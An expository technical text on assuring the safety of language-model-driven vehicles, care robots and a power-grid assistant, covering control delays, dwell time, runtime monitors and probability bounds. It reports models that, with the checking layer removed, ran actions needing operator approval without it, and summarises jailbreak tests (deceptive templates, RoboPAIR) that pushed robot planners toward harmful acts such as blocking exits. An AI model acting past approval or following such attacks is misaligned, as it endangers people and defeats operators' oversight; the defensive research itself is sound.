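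A two-second delay therefore caps k at about 0.79 per second. With an error of one metre, the controller may move the car back at no more than 0.79 m/s, and near that cap the car would weave for a long time. The equation also sets the cap too high for language models, because it assumes continuous measurements. If the model answers every two seconds, always from data two seconds old, and the controller holds each answer until the next, the cap falls to 0.5 per second. It is lower still for a real car, because steering changes the car's heading first and then its position.

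Two driving experiments show that the effect of outdated information depends on which part of the system has it. *SWIFT* (2026) delayed the final commands in simulated driving, so the car kept its previous throttle, brake and steering settings until the new ones arrived. The driving score was 75.6 with a delay of 0.1 seconds, 50.2 with half a second and 11.3 with a full second, at which point fewer than 1% of the routes succeeded. In *AutoMoT* (2026), a fast part chose the actions while a slower part supplied an interpretation of the scene that could be a second old. The old interpretation had only a minor effect on the quality of the plans. The two tests used different measures, but both support using a fast part to choose actions and a slower part to interpret the scene. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) also trains the fast part with context of varying age, so that it learns to handle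 outdated context.

The acceptable delay depends on the vehicle. In the Navigation-GPT encounter, the ships were 7.4 minutes from their closest approach, so an answer that took ten seconds would have used only about 2% of the available time.

Plans also need an expiry rule. In an early version of DrivingBench, the software was designed to hide the planning delay. During one test the car moved 2.4 metres while the model planned, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the car no longer matched the start of the path. Ramabadran and colleagues switched to showing the models the age of every picture and braking when a command expired. With this change, Fable's car often stopped between commands, and from a standstill the steering wheel took about four seconds to complete most of a turn, twice as long as when the car was moving. Du and Chan's model of these systems keeps the last setting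 when a call to the language model fails. That is fine for a preference such as a smooth ride, but a following distance chosen for a dry road becomes dangerous when it rains. It is safer to return such settings to a cautious default.

### How two stable controllers can be unstable together

Each time a language model changes the weights, it in effect installs a different controller. Engineers can test every one of them and find that each brings the vehicle back to its course, yet changing between them can still drive it away. The lecture slides in TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems* give a standard example with two variables, x₁ and x₂, which could stand for errors in position and heading. Both should return to zero. Their rates of change are

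- under controller 1: x₁′ = −x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂′ = −100x₁ − x₂
- under controller 2: x₁′ = −x₁ + 100x₂ and x₂′ = −10x₁ − x₂

With either controller alone, the errors swing back and forth about five times a second and die away. On a graph of x₁ against x₂, they follow a stretched spiral towards zero, which is tall and narrow for controller 1 and low and wide for controller 2. If the system instead uses controller 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs and controller 2 whenever they have the same sign, each controller is active only on the part of its spiral that leads outwards. An error of 1 in x₁ becomes an error of about 3 in x₂ after a twentieth of a second, then about 9 in x₁. After one full turn, which takes a fifth of a second, the error has grown about 80-fold.

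The remedy is to change controllers less often. In 1999 Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching between stable linear controllers is safe if it is slow enough on average. The argument uses an energy-like measure of the error for each controller. For controller 1 this can be V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂², and for controller 2, V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂². While a controller is active, its own measure shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t). At a change, the new measure can be up to ten times as large as the old one. The errors die out if the shrinkage outweighs the jumps, so the average time T between changes must satisfy

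10·e^(−2T) < 1, or T > ln(10)/2 ≈ 1.15 seconds

In general, errors are guaranteed to decay if T exceeds ln(μ)/(2λ), where μ is the largest possible jump and λ is the rate at which errors decay. The condition is not necessary, since some faster switching does no harm. In the example, swapping the two controllers' regions would make the errors decay faster than they would under either controller alone.

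A slow language model has an advantage here. If it changes the settings every five seconds, it easily meets the 1.15-second condition. A heavy ship, however, may take much longer to settle. If its errors decay at 0.05 per second and μ is still 10, the average time between changes must exceed 23 seconds. Software outside the language model can enforce the wait. (Two agents that keep undoing each other's settings could also cause rapid switching, and the case on software agents covers conflicts of that kind.)

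A fixed minimum wait between controller changes is easier to justify than a minimum average wait. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) describes a system for which a certain wait guarantees stability if it separates every two consecutive changes, but may not if it holds only on average. For systems with both delays and switching, *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* (Vu and Morgansen) gives a joint condition that requires delays to be short enough and changes to be rare enough. A language model with no maximum response time can't meet the delay requirement, so the controller needs to ignore any answer that arrives after a set time limit.

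The 1999 theorem also assumes a bounded set of controllers that all settle at or above some minimum rate. An unrestricted language model could propose settings outside any such set, which is another reason to confine its proposals to an approved range.

### The simplex architecture

A stable controller can still drive a vehicle into an obstacle, such as a stopped lorry in its lane. The simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance, directly addresses collisions and other forbidden states. It combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a simpler verified controller as a backup, and a monitor that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that keeps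 fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller before recovery becomes impossible. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup can keep the system within its limits from that state onward. The monitor shrinks the set of recoverable states by a margin for how far the system could move before the next check, and hands over control when the system reaches the edge of the smaller set.

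Suppose a car approaches a stopped lorry at 15 m/s, and its backup is full braking at 6 m/s². Up to 0.3 seconds can pass between a check and the brakes taking effect, and the untrusted controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. The car would then cover 4.6 metres, reach 15.6 m/s and need another 20.3 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch to the backup when the lorry is still about 25 metres away. This distance does not depend on the language model's response time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller proposes actions and the monitor determines whether it may carry them out.

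The calculation depends on the brakes and the road. On ice that limits braking to 2 m/s², the same monitor would still switch at 25 metres, and the car would hit the lorry at nearly 13 m/s. The monitor also has to detect the lorry, so it faces the same problem with learned perception as in the Uber crash. If engineers assume ice all year round, the switching distance grows to about 65 metres, and the backup will often take over unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off more generally. Rules that predict only one control step ahead need little computation, but they become overcautious when the underlying safety proof covers only a small region. Control barrier functions, which the care robot case explains, can adjust a command slightly instead of replacing the whole controller.

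A backup can also be hard to verify in advance, especially if it is an MPC. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of their simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

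Handing control back to the untrusted controller is also risky, because a simplex system is itself a switched system. The monitor in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) does so only once the vehicle is safe and stable again. If it handed control back as soon as the vehicle was safe, the two controllers could alternate rapidly and reintroduce the dwell-time problem.

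Researchers have begun to apply the architecture to language models that drive. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) added a monitor to a driving model that takes instructions in words. The monitor switches to a backup when the planned path conflicts with the navigation command, for example when the model plans to turn left but the route goes right. It does not measure the distance to other cars, so a vehicle would need a second monitor to check for collision risk.

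### What the September survey finds unanalysed

Du and Chan write that two questions are "largely unanalyzed" in the literature on language models in physical systems. One is whether the controller copes with uncertain targets and limits set by a language model. The other is whether the system stays stable when a language model triggers mode changes. They add that researchers almost never prove that a group of vehicles remains stable after a language model changes its members' roles or the connections between them. This gap would matter for a platoon.

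Du and Chan outline a proof that the vehicle stays within a certain distance of its intended behaviour if the fast loop tolerates small disturbances and the language model's error has a known bound. The distance shrinks as the error does. They call this a design template rather than a theorem because nobody can yet reliably bound the error of a language model, which may be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

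When a language model tunes a controller, engineers can avoid part of this difficulty by limiting the values it can set. For example, if software keeps the following distance between 20 and 40 metres, the model's error can't exceed 20 metres, however bad its reasoning. Engineers must then show that the controller is stable for every value in that range and every permitted sequence of changes, which is laborious but doesn't require understanding the language model. This approach doesn't work when the model chooses between modes, because a limit on numerical error doesn't prevent a wrong choice, such as moving into the wrong lane.

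The experiments leave the same gap. Atsuta's simulation paused while the language model produced its output. Baumann's tests measured how well the car followed an instruction after its settings changed, but not how it behaved under the worst sequence of changes. Du and Chan found no benchmark that measures whether a system stays stable while a language model disturbs it.

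## A care robot checked in three stages

The guards in the vehicle cases mostly prevent collisions. A robot that visits people in their rooms can also do harm without touching anyone, for example by filming in a bathroom or waking a resident who needs sleep. No single check covers all these risks, so designers combine several and then have to work out what the combination guarantees.

A position paper of May 2026 illustrates its approach to safety assurance with an imaginary service robot in a home for older people. The robot has wheels, an arm, cameras and lidar, and a language model plans its rounds. The system applies three checks. The first compares the plan with the instructions and the home's policy, the second compares it with the present state of the building, and the third supervises the robot while it moves. The paper includes no experiments.

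### One plan and three checks

A caregiver tells the robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, find out whether each resident is well and has had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The language model turns this into a sequence of visits, assessments and deliveries.

The policy check runs before the robot observes anything. It confirms that the caregiver is authorised to give the order, then compares the plan with the instruction and the rules. It would reject a plan that left out the water, entered a room during rest hours without the caregiver's permission, or took the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The check can approve a plan, refuse it, or send it back with a question.

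The building check uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is within its operational design domain. That domain covers the home's rules as well as physical conditions, since a robot may be able to drive down a crowded corridor at an hour when the home forbids it. On this round, staff are performing a clinical procedure in room 15, so the check removes that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to room 12 is dim, so the robot may use it only below a set speed.

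The movement check runs continuously, at the same rate as the robot's controller. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the arm's force when the robot hands over a glass. In room 18, someone has moved the furniture and blocked the delivery point. The movement check can't resolve this, so it sends an updated map back to the building check, which can restrict the plan or refer the problem to the caregiver.

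Limits from the different checks add up. The lowest speed limit applies, and a zone that any check forbids stays forbidden.

A round can be safe in this sense and still provide poor care. Nobody has looked in on the resident in room 15, and nobody will unless the caregiver reads the message. The designers acknowledge that a check that blocked every plan would have a perfect safety record.

### How one guarantee becomes the next assumption

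The three checks fit together through assume-guarantee contracts. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, define a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours that the component may assume and G the set that it promises. A component with possible behaviours M satisfies the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

The contract requires the guarantee to hold whenever the assumption holds. If the assumption fails, the contract requires nothing, so a component can satisfy it and still be involved in an accident.

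For the robot, the contracts are roughly these:

| Check | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | An authorised person gave the order | The plan visits only permitted rooms, handles water deliveries correctly and breaks no rule |
| Building | The policy guarantee holds | The robot stays within its operational design domain and its speed limit |
| Movement | The robot is within that domain and speed limit | The robot collides with nobody, uses no excessive force, and corrects itself or stops if it breaks a limit |

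When engineers combine contracts, the combined contract includes all the separate guarantees. They remove any assumption that another component's guarantee already ensures. Here the only assumption the outside world must still satisfy is that an authorised person gave the order.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) also gives the standard rule for replacing a part. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, so any component that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The home could therefore install a building check that also works in dark corridors without redoing the argument for the other two.

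The chain as worded is incomplete, because the movement check also depends on an accurate model of how the robot moves and on working brakes. Neither the policy check nor the building check establishes these, so strictly they belong in the list of outside assumptions, along with the authorised order.

### What three probabilities add up to

No check delivers its guarantee every time. Suppose the policy guarantee holds in 99% of rounds, the building guarantee in 98% and the movement guarantee in 99.5%. In 1,000 rounds that makes 10, 20 and 5 failures. The worst case is that no two fall in the same round, which spoils 35 rounds and leaves 965. In general,

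P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 = 0.965

This bound holds however the failures depend on one another. It is also the tightest bound that can be derived from the three numbers alone, which follows from a more general result that Salako proved in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (2025).

At the other extreme, all the policy and movement failures occur in the 20 rounds where the building check fails, and the probability is 0.98. If the failures were independent, the probability would be 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995, or about 0.9653, barely above the worst case. Delahaye and Caillaud prove that engineers may multiply the probabilities like this when the contracts depend on separate random inputs. The robot's checks all deal with the same plan, so that theorem doesn't apply.

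When every stage has to succeed, shared failures raise the overall success rate for given individual rates, because the failures occur in fewer rounds. They have the opposite effect on redundant checks, where one success is enough, as the case of the grid agent shows. The overall success rate can never exceed that of the weakest stage, so this robot's would still be 0.98 if its policy and movement checks were perfect.

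Whether 0.965 is good enough depends on how serious the failures are. At three rounds a day, it allows about one unsafe round every ten days. An unsafe round could be a visit during someone's nap or a collision, and the bound does not distinguish between them.

### A lower bound that is too high

The simple bound is pessimistic because it subtracts a round twice if two checks fail in it. Designers who know how often that happens can add something back. The position paper adds back all three pairs. With F₁, F₂ and F₃ for the failures of the three checks, its bound B2 is

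p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 + P(F₁ and F₂) + P(F₁ and F₃) + P(F₂ and F₃)

The paper wrongly presents this formula as a lower bound on safety. Suppose the three checks only ever fail together, with probability q. Each check then holds with probability 1 − q, and each pair fails together with probability q. The formula gives a safety probability of 3(1 − q) − 2 + 3q = 1, but the true probability is 1 − q. The formula subtracts q three times, once for each check, and adds it back three times, once for each pair, so it counts a round in which all three checks fail as safe.

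The formula overestimates the probability of safety by exactly the probability that all three checks fail together, so it is an upper bound. This agrees with the Bonferroni inequality, which *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, 2017) states in general form. The probability that at least one event occurs is no less than the sum of the individual probabilities minus the sum of the probabilities that each pair occurs together. A lower bound on the probability of failure gives an upper bound on the probability of safety. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (2025) has the same ordering, and its upper bound on failure adds back the probabilities that three events occur together.

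The position paper's appendix repeats the formula, and the error is visible in its worked example. The three checks hold with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, each pair fails together with probability 0.02, and all three fail together with probability 0.004. The appendix calculates a lower bound of 0.830, which is higher than the exact value of 0.826. It warns that the bound looks better as joint failures increase and shouldn't serve as a certificate, but still treats it as valid.

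A correct version adds back only two of the three pairs, ideally the two largest:

P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 + P(F₁ and F₂) + P(F₂ and F₃)

A round with three failures is now subtracted three times and added back twice, so it counts as unsafe once. A round with two failures counts as unsafe once or twice, and a round with one failure counts once. Every unsafe round is therefore counted at least once. For checks that only fail together, the bound gives 1 − q, which is exact. For the appendix's figures, it gives 0.81.

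*Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (Patil and Tanaka, 2021) calls this Hunter's bound and also describes one by Kwerel, which needs only the sum of the pairwise probabilities. With three events, Kwerel's bound adds back two thirds of that sum, which also gives 0.81 here. The paper applies such bounds to the chance that a robot hits an obstacle at any step of a planned path. Over 100 simulated paths, the plain sum of the step risks differed from the true risk by an average of 41 percentage points, and Hunter's bound by 9. A path has many steps whose risks overlap heavily, so knowing the pairwise probabilities helps more there than with three checks.

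### What the exact form requires

An exact expression also exists, from the chain rule of probability:

P(all three hold) = P(policy) × P(building, given policy) × P(movement, given policy and building)

The second factor is the share of rounds in which the building guarantee held, counting only rounds in which the policy guarantee held. The third factor counts only rounds in which both held. The guarantees need not be independent, because the factors already account for any dependence between them.

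To measure these factors, someone has to establish whether each guarantee held. The check's approvals are not enough, because a policy check that passes a bad plan records the same approval as it would for a good one. Staff would have to review a sample of rounds and judge the plans themselves.

Suppose the reviewers examine 1,000 rounds. The policy guarantee held in 990, the building guarantee in 972 of those, and the movement guarantee in 968 of those. The factors are 0.990, 0.982 and 0.996, and their product is 0.968, which the reviewers could have found by counting the safe rounds. Splitting the number into factors saves work only if the evidence for them comes from different sources, such as a laboratory for the movement check and a panel of caregivers for the plans. Each test must then use cases like those the earlier stages let through. A new language model that writes different plans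 can change all three factors.

The chain-rule example in the position paper's appendix puts the robot's safety at 0.857, but the paper elsewhere gives the exact value as 0.826. The chain-rule figures imply that the policy and building checks fail together in 4.3% of rounds, while the other calculation assumes 2%.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and stated assumptions into one probability. In the paper's example, a car's emergency brake uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two readings are accurate, so the median must be too, whatever the camera reports. The researchers proved this case and used simulations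 for the remaining conditions. This gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system with the same amount of computation. The care robot's movement check could use similar guarantees from suppliers, but no supplier guarantees that a caregiver's instruction will be interpreted correctly.

Engineers need about 600 independent rounds without a failure to claim a 99.5% success rate with 95% confidence. If they make three claims at 95% confidence each, they can be only 85% confident that all three are true, by the same arithmetic that produced 0.965.

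### Control barrier functions

The movement check can meet its guarantee by using a control barrier function, which limits how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe region. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) uses a quantity h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must keep h from falling faster than a limit that shrinks to zero as h does. In the simplest version, the limit is proportional to h.

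If the robot must stay half a metre from a resident, h is the distance d minus 0.5. With a constant of 1 per second, the rule is

closing speed ≤ 1 × (d − 0.5)

A robot 1.5 metres away is allowed to approach at up to 1 metre a second. The limit falls to 0.5 metres a second at 1 metre, and to 0.1 metres a second at 0.6 metres. If the robot starts at 1.5 metres and always moves at the limit, its distance after t seconds is 0.5 + e^(−t) metres, which never reaches 0.5.

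Unlike the simplex architecture, the check makes only the smallest correction that satisfies the rule. If the planner commands 0.3 metres a second at a distance of 1 metre, the check leaves the command unchanged, but it reduces a command of 0.8 to 0.5. The rule also brings the robot back after a disturbance. If someone bumps the robot to 0.4 metres from the resident, it must back away at 0.1 metres a second or more.

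The safety proof requires that, in every state, at least one available command satisfies the rule. Closing speed includes the resident's own movement, so if she walks towards the robot at 1.2 metres a second from 1.5 metres away, it has to retreat at 0.2 metres a second. If a wall behind it prevents this, a fallback has to take over. When the robot is 1.5 metres away and closing at the maximum speed the rule allows, it has to slow down at 1 metre per second squared to keep following the rule. A robot with weaker brakes needs a smaller constant. The proof also assumes the measured distance is correct. If the sensors place the resident 0.2 metres too far away, the robot may come within 0.3 metres of her.

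### RoboGuard

A rule such as "do not harm humans" is harder to turn into a formula than a distance, because what it forbids depends on what is in the room. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans against such rules. The designer supplies a list of the robot's actions and the rules in words. During operation, a separate language model reads the rules and the robot's current map, but never receives the user's messages. It then writes specific constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. For example, once a person appears on the map, a constraint may forbid the robot to drive to that spot. A conventional program compares the plan with these constraints and replaces the plan if it breaks any.

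The researchers tested RoboGuard on a robot planner based on GPT-4o, an older model that also wrote the constraints. They chose seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, knocking a shelf onto someone and secretly watching a person. They worded each one in ten ways and ran the resulting 70 requests in three kinds of simulated environment, which made 210 trials per method of attack. Some attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that searches for wordings that get around a model's safety training. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

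| Form of the harmful request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, run against the guarded robot | not applicable | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map and RoboGuard's internal constraints | not applicable | 5.2% |

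RoboGuard also let through all ten harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. Zero successes in 35 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second part always enforces the constraints it receives. The remaining failures therefore come from the language model that writes the constraints, which sometimes failed, for example, to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. When the researchers stopped that model from reasoning step by step, the success rate of attacks in the office environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, so it can't protect a person who is missing from the map.

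These figures suggest that 0.99 is optimistic for the policy check if someone is trying to misuse the robot. They don't measure the rate in a care home, where most orders come from well-meaning caregivers. The probability for each stage depends on the setting, including whether anyone is attacking the system.

### Whether three stages are necessary

The position paper goes further than recommending three checks. It argues that any adequate design needs at least three independently certified stages, because the necessary information arrives at three different times. It sets three requirements:

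- The policy check must finish before the robot acts, and must use only information available before anyone observes the building.
- The building check must use sensor data from the time of the round.
- The movement check must use the actual movement, which doesn't exist until the robot is under way.

According to the paper, a design that merges two of these checks either breaks a requirement or runs them one after the other inside a single component, in which case it still counts as having separate stages.

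The first requirement already contains much of the conclusion. The designers justify it on the grounds that physical actions often can't be undone, which is a good reason to check a plan before acting, but not before observing the building. A home with sensors in its corridors could use them to observe the building first, then check the plan against both policy and current conditions while the robot is still on its charger. RoboGuard similarly applies its rules to the current map before it lets a plan proceed. Some policies require observation, since whether a visit disturbs a resident may depend on whether she is asleep. A separate early check matters more when the robot has to drive somewhere to observe, because an unauthorised plan would otherwise be under way before it was checked.

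Counting merged checks as hidden stages also rules out counterexamples to the claim, since a single component that did all three jobs would count as three stages. *VerAct*, by Nguyen, reports a two-layer design in which a language model proposes actions and a symbolic program verifies them. In 28,080 episodes it broke none of its constraints and completed 80.1% of the tasks. Those constraints are limits on medication and spending, or requirements to complete certain steps first, so the result shows two layers can be enough for rules of that kind. It doesn't test the claim for a robot that moves among people.

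The paper also argues that engineers can estimate the chain-rule factors only if the stages are separate, but the chain rule works for any three conditions that a reviewer can recognise in the record of a round, however many programs produced that record. Separate stages are therefore not necessary, but they make it easier to test or replace one part without opening up the others, which is a strong practical reason to build the robot this way.

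The point about timing holds only for robots that could hurt people. Such a robot needs a check while it moves, because no approval before departure can rule out a collision with someone who steps into the corridor two minutes later. A robot too light and slow to injure anyone wouldn't need that check, and engineers could establish this in advance. The designers dismiss such worst-case limits as too conservative for practical use, but that claim deserves testing for a robot that carries water.

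### Replies on latency, learned safety and dependent data

Three checks in a row take time. The designers reply that their scheme is for robots whose plans cover longer periods than the checks take, and they leave full measurements to future work. The combined delay matters less than it seems to, because the checks run at different times. RoboGuard needs one call to a language model, with about 4,300 tokens (word fragments), which is acceptable before the robot sets off. A control barrier function needs only a small calculation at each step and doesn't wait for the language model. Checks on explicit rules can also be fast. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) reports less than 10 milliseconds per action in 1,980 sessions with AI agents. The greater risk is that an approval goes out of date. The building check may clear room 12 a minute before a nurse closes it, so approvals need an expiry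 time, as the vehicle commands did.

Another objection is that training the planner to behave safely could make the outer checks unnecessary. The designers regard training and contracts as complementary, and doubt that training alone could meet the demands of certification. RoboGuard's results support them on deliberate attacks. The planner's own training stopped nearly all plain requests, but RoboPAIR got past it more than nine times in ten. RoboGuard also relies on a trained language model to interpret its rules, however, so the guard itself still depends partly on learned judgement. Nguyen found that performance fell by 41% when language models verified their own actions, mainly because they confused the order of events or made errors in arithmetic. A conventional program is better for checking a dose limit, but the robot still needs a learned component to recognise the hammer as a weapon.

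The hardest objection concerns the data behind the probabilities. Standard statistical guarantees assume independent samples from a stable source. The designers overstate the difficulty when they argue that language models violate these assumptions because each step of a plan depends on earlier steps and the same instruction can produce different plans. Dependence between steps does no harm if engineers treat a whole round as one sample, and results that vary can still be independent, as the throws of a die are.

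Dependence between rounds weakens the evidence they provide. Suppose the robot completes 600 rounds in 20 days, and a wrong map affects every round on the day it occurs. The engineers then have closer to 20 independent samples than 600, far too few to support a claim of 99.5%. Some statistical methods allow each result to depend on earlier ones, but the designers know of none that also handles several different stages and the failures they share through a common language model. Until one exists, the designers present their formulas as targets for certification, not as certificates that a care home could use.

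Conditions also change after the tests. If the home replaces the language model, the contracts stay the same but engineers have to measure the probabilities again. For smaller changes, the designers propose contracts in which a slight breach of an assumption only slightly weakens the guarantee. This is feasible for movement, because engineers can calculate how much extra room a robot needs to stop if it exceeds its speed limit by 5%. For the policy check, nobody yet has a comparable measure of how far a plan departs from what the caregiver meant.

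## A power grid assistant that needs an operator's approval

The care robot's checks could pass a problem to a caregiver, and the argument assumed she would decide well. An assistant for electricity control rooms makes that kind of decision a formal step. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) connect a language model to a digital twin of the Greek high-voltage network. Conventional software between the two checks every action the model proposes, and some actions also need an operator's approval.

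Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid. They expect it to displace human labour gradually and leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time. Control rooms have adopted AI more slowly. TenneT, which runs the grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, was among the first companies to put an AI-based advice tool in one. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) wrote in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* that such deployments were still at an early stage.

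### From a question to a logged action

Suppose an operator asks whether the Greek network would have stayed within its limits at seven yesterday evening with lines 12 and 17 both out of service. The language model can only request one of nine approved tools or give a final answer, each in a fixed format. Here it requests the line-outage simulation and supplies the hour and the two line numbers. The checking layer treats this request as data and never runs it as code. It checks that the tool is on the list, that the arguments are valid (an impossible date fails, for example) and that the model has not already made the same call for this question.

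The three tools that need the operator's approval are the line-outage simulation and two that start forecasts. The design requires approval for any tool that can change the state of the system, send notifications or start an outside process. Before such a tool runs, the layer pauses and shows the operator a prompt that explains the proposal.

The prompt relies on a single-use token that works only for this operator, session, tool and set of arguments. The token expires after five minutes unless the company sets another limit. If two requests use the same token at once, only one succeeds. The operator has to confirm in the prompt itself, so a chat message claiming that the shift manager has already agreed has no effect.

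After the operator approves, a conventional solver calculates the voltages and line loads for that hour. Its model of the network has 35 nodes and 46 lines, and it spreads the measured national load equally over 20 points, so the results are approximate. The language model receives only a summary of the results as numbered facts. It refers to each fact by its label, such as F1 for the lowest voltage, and the layer fills in the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number of its own, the layer shows a standard summary instead of the answer. Each answer ends with a list of the facts and a line that names the tool and its arguments. A permanent log records the request, the approval and the outcome.

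*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same division of labour, with the language model planning and explaining while trusted solvers calculate. It also recommends checking that each result respects physical and operating limits before anyone reads it. The Greek layer reports breaches of limits and flags missing or implausible data, but it certifies only where a number came from.

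### Four rules and a separate score for usefulness

The layer enforces four rules:

- Only tools on the approved list run.
- No request exceeds its step budget, which is normally five.
- No action with side effects runs without an operator's approval.
- Every number in the results comes from the solver, the database or the checked request, and the layer inserts it.

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 test tasks. Most were ordinary questions, but the set also included malformed requests, missing data, failed services and 14 attacks, such as false claims of authority and attempts to use a token a second time. They ran every task three times with each of four language models, and none of the 1,416 runs broke a rule. The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds to requests that took about two seconds.

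In another three rounds, the researchers removed the layer and kept one of the models. All 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without approval, and all the numbers were supported in only 39% of the answers. The first result was almost inevitable because nothing was left that could ask for approval, but it shows that the protection comes from the layer and not from the model.

In a separate series of 590 runs with the smallest model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, the assistant again broke no rule but completed only 93.7% of its tasks. Some failures were harmless, such as replies in the wrong format. In 11 runs, however, the model chose the wrong tool or arguments. For example, it reported forecast generation instead of forecast load, or simulated the neighbouring hour. Every number in those answers was genuine and had a correct label and source, but it was not the number requested. A more capable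 model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the rules would still not catch the ones that remained.

### What a clean record can support

If every run has the same chance p of breaking a rule, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,416 runs this gives about 0.2%, the figure behind the researchers' claim that compliance is at least 99.8%. But the runs repeat 118 tasks, and the researchers set the models to give nearly the same output each time. The bound depends heavily on what counts as an independent trial:

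| Unit | Number | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,416 | 0.2% |
| Tasks | 118 | 2.5% |
| Differently worded requests | 87 | 3.4% |
| Tasks that need approval (third rule only) | 15 | 18% |

In a control room that makes 100 requests a day, a rate of 0.2% would mean a breach about every five days, and 2.5% would mean two or three a day. The lower rows are somewhat too pessimistic, since four different models do not propose exactly the same calls. The upper row is too optimistic. Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge that repeated tasks are not independent samples of live operation and that their bounds describe only this set of tasks. An attacker's requests would not be a random sample either.

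The better reason for confidence is that the layer is conventional software, which runs the same few checks whichever model makes the request. If it fails, the cause will probably be a programming error or a tool that someone wrongly listed as harmless. Another thousand runs of the same tasks would be unlikely to reveal either, but reading the code would. The researchers have published the code, and they name formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code follows its rules, as a natural next step. The layer is the kind of small guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. However, false measurements can mislead both the model and the layer, as the next case explains, and inspecting the code cannot prevent this.

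### A program gave the approvals

No operators took part in the test. When a task needed approval, the test program gave it. The test therefore shows that actions needing approval waited for it, but not whether a person would have approved the right ones.

In 3 of the 60 ordinary approval runs, the model proposed an outage of one line when the task had asked for two. The approval rule counted these runs as successes because it compares the action with the approval, not with the original request. The operator is supposed to notice the missing line. If she doesn't, she may conclude that the network can survive losing both lines when the solver has tested the loss of only one.

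The actions that need approval are also low-risk. The assistant can't open a circuit breaker, so a careless approval produces a misleading simulation or an unwanted forecast, not a blackout. Extending the design to switching would make mistakes more serious and expose a gap in the approval tokens, which are tied to an action's arguments but not to the condition of the grid. If a line failed two minutes after the prompt appeared, the approval would still be valid for another three minutes.

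Mylonas and colleagues plan to compare operators' work with and without the assistant in a simulated control room. They want to find out, among other things, whether operators notice when the assistant draws an answer from the wrong source.

### How often people catch wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Some of the clearest numbers on it come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

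| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

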